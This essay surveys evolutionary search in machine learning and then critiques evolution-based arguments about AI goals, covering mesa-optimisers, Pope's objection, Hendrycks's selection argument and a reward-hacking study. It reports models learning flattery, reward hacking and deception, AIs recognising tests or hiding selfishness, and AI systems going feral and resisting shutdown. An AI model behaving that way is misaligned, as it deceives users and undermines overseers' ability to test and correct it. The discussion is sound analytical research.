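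The number of variants needed also depends on how answers are scored. Cho and Han (2026) note in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a single pair can be enough if the score measures how much probability the model gave to the right answer. Marking answers only right or wrong often takes about 30. If two copies each have an 80 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their results are independent, they tie 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A tie gives no reason to favour either copy, and using more questions makes ties rarer. Cho and Han conclude that some failures with small populations come from how researchers adjust the scores rather than from having too few variants.

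### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The usual method for this kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely. A common version is GRPO, which compares answers to the same question. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested GRPO against an evolution strategy on four tasks, and Qiu and colleagues did so with seven models on one task, Countdown. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, for instance 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.) Both groups used 30 copies. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

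| Model and task | Study | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion, Countdown | Qiu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, Countdown | Qiu and colleagues | 31.2 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, Countdown | Qiu and colleagues | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion, Countdown | Hoy and colleagues | 20.5 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion, mathematics | Hoy and colleagues | 61.8 | 68.8 | 74.0 |
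| Qwen 3, 4 billion, chemistry | Hoy and colleagues | 63.4 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion, reading | Hoy and colleagues | 83.7 | 86.6 | 88.1 |

Qiu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of scored answers, and tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model while keeping the evolution strategy's settings fixed, so their comparison doesn't seem to have favoured the evolution strategy. The smaller margins in the other study are probably a better guide to what to expect, since they cover more than one kind of task. Those margins also depend on how long training lasts. After 100 steps instead of 300, the evolution strategy had reached only 68.1 per cent in chemistry, behind GRPO.

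When Hoy and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy, run for 100 steps on each task, moved the parameters about 90 times as far as GRPO did. They explain most of this movement as a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task. By their formula, the distance after T steps should be α√(dT/N), where α is the step size, d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. For a step size of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, that gives 86.6 after the first task and 173.2 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

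The wandering may do harm. Over the four tasks, the score of the model trained by the evolution strategy fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the score of the model trained with GRPO rose slightly. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 steps per task, the evolution strategy's model also got markedly worse at the tasks it had learned first. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reaches the harsher conclusion stated in its title. Fine-tuning by selection seems safest when it is brief and the model has only one task to learn.

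Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Most of a model's parameters are arranged in rectangular grids. Changing every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid independently takes 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead draw one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and change each entry by the product of its row and column numbers. The variants can then share most of their calculations, which makes training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that this shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the sampling variance for a grid of that size in a simplified model. Their own version needs one test per random direction instead of two, and it did better in 11 of 14 equal-time comparisons.

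On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35 per cent when trained with EGGROLL and 23 per cent when trained with GRPO for the same time on the same hardware. But Sarkar and colleagues had chosen a type of model that leaves more memory free for testing variants. With the more common transformer models, the two methods performed about equally.

They also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, which is much harder than fine-tuning. Training worked badly with two variants per step. With 1,048,576 variants per step, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each character of new text, which was better than the 3.58 needed by a transformer trained by backpropagation. But the evolved model took about 180 times as many hours of computing. The comparison also favored the evolved model because the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, and engineers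 normally use more effective versions of it. The result is most relevant to people with plenty of computing power but little data, since both models learned from the same amount of text at each step.

### When a language model writes the variants

In another kind of evolutionary search, the population consists of computer programs and a language model writes the mutations. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of programs written to solve the same problem. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and a test, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. The next round of rewriting starts from the high scorers.

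One standard problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.63586. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports 2.63598 for an open-source system built on the same idea, and 2.93956 for 32 circles, where AlphaEvolve had 2.93794. AlphaEvolve remained ahead at packing 11 or 12 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The differences in the circle totals are tiny, so they are weak evidence of which system would do better on other problems.

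Ablation, which means removing one component at a time, is more informative. With 32 circles, only the complete version of CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve. With 26, a naive version needed more than twice as many tests to match the complete one. Showing the language model other programs from the population as inspiration, which works a little like recombination, also helped. So did an archive that keeps the best program of each of several kinds, instead of only the best overall.

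The information available to the language model also affects the results. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that searches the scientific literature before it proposes a change. On a circle-packing task, the system raised the score from 0.389 to 2.735 without the literature search and to 2.981 with it. On a task of predicting molecular properties, it raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 without the search and to 0.815 with it.

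*CVEvolve* (2026) gives the language model still more freedom, letting it inspect the data, write its own tests and look at plots within each round. On a problem in scientific data processing, its best program had an error of 0.12 on unseen data. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, had an error of 0.23 after 500 rounds. CVEvolve's developers made the comparison, and it covers only one problem, but it fits the other results. Better proposals reduce the selection needed, much as better calculations did for enzyme designers.

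The Darwin Gödel Machine applies such a search to the program that does the rewriting. It is named after an older idea, the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Hardly any useful change to a complicated program comes with such a proof, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses testing instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. It picks one as a parent, and that agent edits its own code to make a new agent. The system discards new agents that can no longer edit code and archives the rest, including some that score lower than their parents. A poor agent may later have an excellent descendant, so the search can continue through drops in score that would stop a search that kept only the best agent.

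On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Versions without self-editing or without the archive did worse. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and procedures around it.

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change what the system selects for and what it can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, much as poultry breeders judge a rooster by his relatives. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that it improved in several fields.

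### Which of these searches are guided

People guide all these searches as breeders guide a flock, by setting a test that favours the outcome they want. Setting the test can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered hidden requirements only when they saw what the system produced. For example, someone who asks for the fastest program may have to add that it must also give the right answers.

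Variation in an evolution strategy is undirected, because the computer draws its random numbers before any copy has a score and draws them the same way whether the task is Sudoku or chemistry. AlphaEvolve uses directed variation, since its language model reads a description of the problem and writes changes meant to solve it. We could test this much as Luria and Delbrück tested their bacteria, by giving the model the same program with two different goals and comparing its edits before scoring any of them. If edits that suit a goal appeared more often when the model had been given that goal, the variation would be directed.

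Gray hoped to find variation of this kind in nature. In AlphaEvolve, it comes from a language model trained on text and programs that people wrote, so we can't infer from its successes how much undirected mutation could achieve in the wild. An evolution strategy is a better comparison in that respect, but its scoring rule stays fixed while a wild population's environment changes, and it builds a single parent from 30 variants, which has no counterpart in nature.

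Both kinds of search are steered towards higher scores. If someone slightly damaged a model during fine-tuning with an evolution strategy, further training would usually restore its performance. It wouldn't restore the original parameters, because many changes to the parameters don't affect the score, and training has no tendency to reverse those.

### Counting the discarded programs

The losers in these searches are programs, and running them takes computing time. One of the Sudoku runs by Dailey and colleagues had 500 steps with 30 copies each, so it discarded 15,000 models, which had attempted a total of 12 million puzzles. The computer doesn't need to store these models. In the procedure Qiu and colleagues used, it records the number that started each random sequence, applies the changes, scores the model and then subtracts the same changes. Reinforcement learning also rejects answers,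 and on Countdown it usually needed more than five times as many scored answers as the evolutionary search to reach the same accuracy.

Selection can therefore be efficient for fine-tuning, but it is inefficient when there is no good model to start from, as the 180-fold difference in computing time shows. The trial in which Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of 30 copies shows roughly how little selection has to add to an existing model. Each choice supplied at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, so 500 choices supplied at most about 2,450 bits, roughly the information in 300 letters of plain text. Everything else the model needed for the puzzles was already in its 7 billion parameters, most of it from earlier training by gradient descent.

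## Arguments by analogy from evolution to the goals of trained AI

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many of those descendants use contraception. Some researchers take this as a warning that a company could train an AI system for one goal and get a system that pursues another. The mathematical similarity between natural selection and gradient descent can't show whether they are right, because two processes could raise the same score equally well and still produce systems with different goals.

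### From contraception to AI

The argument has five premises:

1. Selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants.
2. Some of those genes built brains that pursue goals.
3. The goals were things like sex, sweet food and company, which tended to lead to descendants at the time. Leaving as many descendants as possible was not among them.
4. Contraception later let people have sex without having children, and many chose to.
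5. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.

It follows that training an AI for a goal need not make the AI want that goal.

Many people want children, but hardly anyone wants as many as possible, so this doesn't contradict the third premise. A man who wanted as many as possible would donate sperm to every clinic that would take it. The first premise doesn't require selection to maximise anything, and in many models selection doesn't. Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise.

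Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an "optimiser" narrowly, as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, and it may produce a model that is also an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a "mesa-optimiser", using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". In their comparison, evolution corresponds to training and the human brain is the mesa-optimiser. Plants are not mesa-optimisers, since they only follow rules of thumb that selection has favoured.

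Their clearest example, which doesn't involve biology, is a hypothetical agent that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward whenever it reaches a door. In training, all the doors happen to be red. Heading for doors and heading for red things therefore earn exactly the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may find its way expertly to a red object, because its skill has carried over but the intended goal hasn't.

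Hubinger and colleagues call this an inner alignment problem, a mismatch between what training rewards and what the model pursues. An outer alignment problem arises earlier, when developers reward something other than what they want. Hubinger and colleagues use contraception to illustrate the inner kind. In a footnote, they say they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny and offer it only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

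Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy much more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents their account of evolution as a warning to anyone who assumes that selecting AIs for friendly answers will produce friendly AIs. An online supplement to the book, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, illustrates the reasoning with squirrels. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter, mate in spring and pass on its genes, but that would take a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating. An urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve, and it worked. Similarly, our taste for sugar was a substitute for a concept of nutrition, and was easier to evolve.

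Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also strengthens whatever improves the score soonest. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would want strange things only loosely connected to what its developers intended, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

Flattery is their main example from current AI. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to do it, which persists even when a user is losing touch with reality. But if people rewarded flattery, the models learned what they were trained to do, and the fault was in the reward, which makes this an outer problem. The case resembles contraception only to the extent that models flatter users in situations where the people giving the rewards would have disapproved.

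### What one case can establish

A single case is enough to refute the claim that selecting for a goal always produces a desire for it. The maze example therefore supports the conclusion that training "need not" produce the intended goal, without any appeal to evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues similarly in an answer to CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) that an agent trained with some reward won't necessarily have the explicit goal of maximising it, or even know what it is. Byrnes considers evolution a perfectly good example of this, but says that people who think it carries too much baggage can use another.

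We learn much less from one case about how often such failures happen. Suppose we start by thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After one failure in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure next time at two thirds. That is higher than the half we started with, but well short of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. The calculation is also valid only if evolution is a fair sample of the processes AI companies use, which is the point in dispute. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the argument, a character asks why anyone would declare the problem intractable on the basis of an analogy when they could study how AI works.

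### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the fifth premise. He points out that selection can change only an animal's genes, which build its brain and reward circuits, and not what the animal has learned. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and everything it has learned is lost at death. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, after which selection makes a single slight change to the genes.

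To copy natural selection, a company would have to train a model for a billion steps, delete it, slightly change its initial settings and start again. No sensible developer would do this, because it would waste nearly all the computing power.

Pope first uses this point against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, while the methods for keeping AI safe stop working. In his view, human abilities grew so suddenly because culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would have accumulated knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes did. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one long training run, so they can't make a comparable gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost. Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very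 fast, for instance if AI systems did AI research, but he thinks we should study that possibility directly.

His objection to the contraception argument is that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. A woman who takes the pill acquired her desires in a world with pharmacies, rather than on the savannah, and her brain had to learn almost everything afresh. In terms of the maze, she is like a new agent trained in mazes with blue doors and still rewarded for reaching red things, rather than an agent trained with red doors and then moved. It would hardly be surprising if the new agent went to the red things.

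He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers may have safety problems too, but they can't learn much about them from that company.

I think this objection succeeds against any attempt to use evolution to predict how badly trained AI will go wrong.

It weakens the modest conclusion less, because learning within a lifetime also fails to turn rewards into goals. Many people believe that heroin would be intensely pleasurable and still refuse to try it, so they don't simply want more of whatever the brain's reward circuits reinforce. Pope considers human learning only somewhat informative about AI, though much more informative than evolution.

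How far Pope is right about humans depends partly on an old dispute in psychology over the roles of genes and learning. Byrnes agrees with him that evolution mostly designed a learning system. Others, such as Steven Pinker, give genes a larger role. Byrnes suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Pinker, which would explain some of the disagreement. If genes specify many of our desires in detail, selection shaped those desires, much as training shapes a model.

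### How Yudkowsky and Soares use the differences

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly, and they think the differences make matters worse. Another of their supplements, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, notes that selection has to fit a whole brain's design into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly. Our ancestors did better if they looked honest and friendly. The genome was too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to produce people who looked honest was often to produce people who cared about honesty. Gradient descent can fit a huge number of separate patterns of conversation into a model, so that shortcut is less necessary.

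(They also say that selection learned only a handful of bits per generation. MacKay's model shows that this isn't a general limit, but their argument needs only a large difference in capacity.)

This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to become honest in the way that humans did. It also weakens the argument from contraception, because the more the two processes differ, the less we can infer about one from the outcome of the other. The extra capacity could also help developers. Selection couldn't give our ancestors a desire to spread their alleles, because no ancestral brain had the concept of an allele. A language model learns from a great deal of text about what people want, so training can build on a concept the model already has.

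Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can understand a value without sharing it, just as you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. That is true, but it shows only that a model that understands a value might not come to share it. They themselves advise using biological analogies with care.

### Breeding, growing up or evolving?

Critics have proposed breeding as a closer comparison. AI developers choose the training material and the tests, as breeders choose which animals mate and which traits to look for. People bred dogs to behave well around people, and most do. Nobody bred them to leave as many descendants as possible in all conditions, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure for not wanting to. Counting dogs as one success would lower the estimate from Laplace's rule from two thirds to a half, which mainly shows how little we can learn from such counting.

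The processes differ in several ways at once:

| Process | What each step changes | What sets the target | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common each allele is | Whatever helps reproduction at the time | Genes |
| Breeding | How common each allele is | The breeder | Genes |
| Learning in one human life | Connections in one brain | Reward circuits, mostly built by genes | What the person teaches others |
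| Gradient descent | Every parameter of a model | The developer | The trained model |

Gradient descent resembles breeding in the third column and human learning in the second. Developers therefore control the target as breeders do, but with a much finer tool. In the maze, they could add some blue doors. An agent that went for red things would then lose rewards, and training would correct it.

But developers have to think of the blue doors first. Breeders also select on what they can see, and other traits can change unexpectedly, as Buckley and Burgess found when their two flocks of sheep came to differ. A dog that is gentle in a house might not guard human interests well if it became far cleverer than its owners, because it might want people who played with it all day. A careful breeder would keep testing the dogs as they got cleverer, which would help as long as they couldn't recognise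 the tests and behave well only during them.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, takes nearly the opposite view to Pope. He compares training to evolution, and a person's learning to what a model picks up from the text it is given during use. Training is slow and needs enormous amounts of data, and training a model on one skill can ruin another. People can learn from an explanation or a few examples, and so can a trained model during a conversation. On this view, a modern person resembles a trained model that meets unfamiliar text, and the contraception argument depends on that resemblance.

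Buckman also points out, as a reason for doubt, that language models already have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about a thousand times as much as the human genome. One of Buckman's readers thinks the essential part of such a model is probably much smaller. Even so, a baby still has most of its values to learn, whereas a model has finished its training before the conversation begins, so we can test it to find out what goals it brings.

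### Models trained to cheat

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports one such test. It compares versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, that had learned to reward hack with versions that hadn't. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. If the models had learned only a narrow trick, they should have behaved normally on other tasks.

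The reward-hacking models became more deceptive. They did substantially worse on all three sets of questions about deception, except that o3-mini was no more prone to making up facts. Yet both models scored zero on the study's main test for misaligned behaviour. A pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger than in the comparison model, but weaker than in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or bad code.

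This is better evidence about language models than anything we can infer from contraception. It shows that rewarding or demonstrating one kind of cheating can change a model's behaviour in situations that the training didn't cover. It also counts against the simple view that a flawed reward produces a thoroughly hostile system. But the GPT-4o version learned from examples of reward hacking rather than discovering the hacks during training on a flawed reward. And an increase in deceptive answers doesn't show whether the model has a goal, in the sense of something it searches for ways to achieve, because bad habits would produce the same scores.

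Results like these show that training can have unintended effects on behaviour, so the analogy isn't needed to support that claim. The results can't support conclusions about superintelligent systems, which nobody can yet test. The analogy can't either, since humans are neither superintelligent nor products of gradient descent. It is now useful only for suggesting what to test, such as whether a model's aims change when it gains options it lacked in training.

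### Selection that nobody designs

A separate argument is that AI systems will themselves evolve, whatever their makers intend. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems differ from one another. New ones resemble old ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate them. Some also spread more than others, as the web browser Chrome did while Internet Explorer died out. Hendrycks concludes that selection will apply to AI and will tend to favour selfish systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, which does not require selfish intentions.

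His mechanism is competition. Suppose most companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, but a few tell theirs not to get caught. Those agents have more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies will copy them. AI generations can also be very short, which would let selection work much faster than it does in animals.

The arithmetic for moths applies here too. If 1 per cent of agents have the weaker rule and companies copy them 10 per cent more often than the others in each round, they will make up half of all agents after about 48 rounds. But if fines and lost customers also reduce their copies by 15 per cent, each round multiplies their numbers relative to the others by 1.1 × 0.85, or 0.935, and their share shrinks. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which way selection will go.

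In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Dog breeding meets all three conditions in that definition, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people often killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated as long as people decide which ones to copy and release.

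They don't think domesticated means safe. People bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. But they doubt that market competition must favour dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Nuclear power has also become safer.

Some important faults in AI, however, are harder to notice than a plane crash. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by only appearing useful. If users prefer an assistant that flatters them, companies will sell more flattering assistants, even if nobody intends harm. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has a far wider range of uses than aircraft or reactors, and that its developers understand it less well. They answer that breeders' selection wasn't blind, even though breeders didn't understand genetics either.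 But they also mention potato varieties that turned out poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. The breeders had chosen the parent plants themselves and still got a result they didn't want.

Hendrycks also worries that a selfish AI could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply counts against the claim that selection first made the system selfish, but a system could become selfish in some other way and then hide it. Even then, hiding would give it no advantage over an honest system that passes the same tests. Selection would favour the selfish system only if its behaviour after release led to more copies of it.

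Some people extend the argument to a single AI with no competitors. Such a system would still consist of many programs and machines, and any part whose effects helped to preserve or multiply that part would tend to become more common. They argue that the system would come to serve the needs of its own hardware, in conditions that could kill us. Selection could operate inside a single system, as the sperm-killing chromosome in fruit flies shows. But it needs differences that persist from copy to copy, and computers can compare copies and repair errors. If a variant gained 1 per cent per round of copying and repairs removed 5 per cent of its copies, it would disappear. Learning would create differences faster than copying errors do, and nobody knows whether repairs could keep up with both.

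Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power and money. Selection could then favour the systems that resist being switched off. They call this going feral, as when domestic animals escape and choose their own mates. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. The outcome would then depend on the goals the systems had when they escaped human control.
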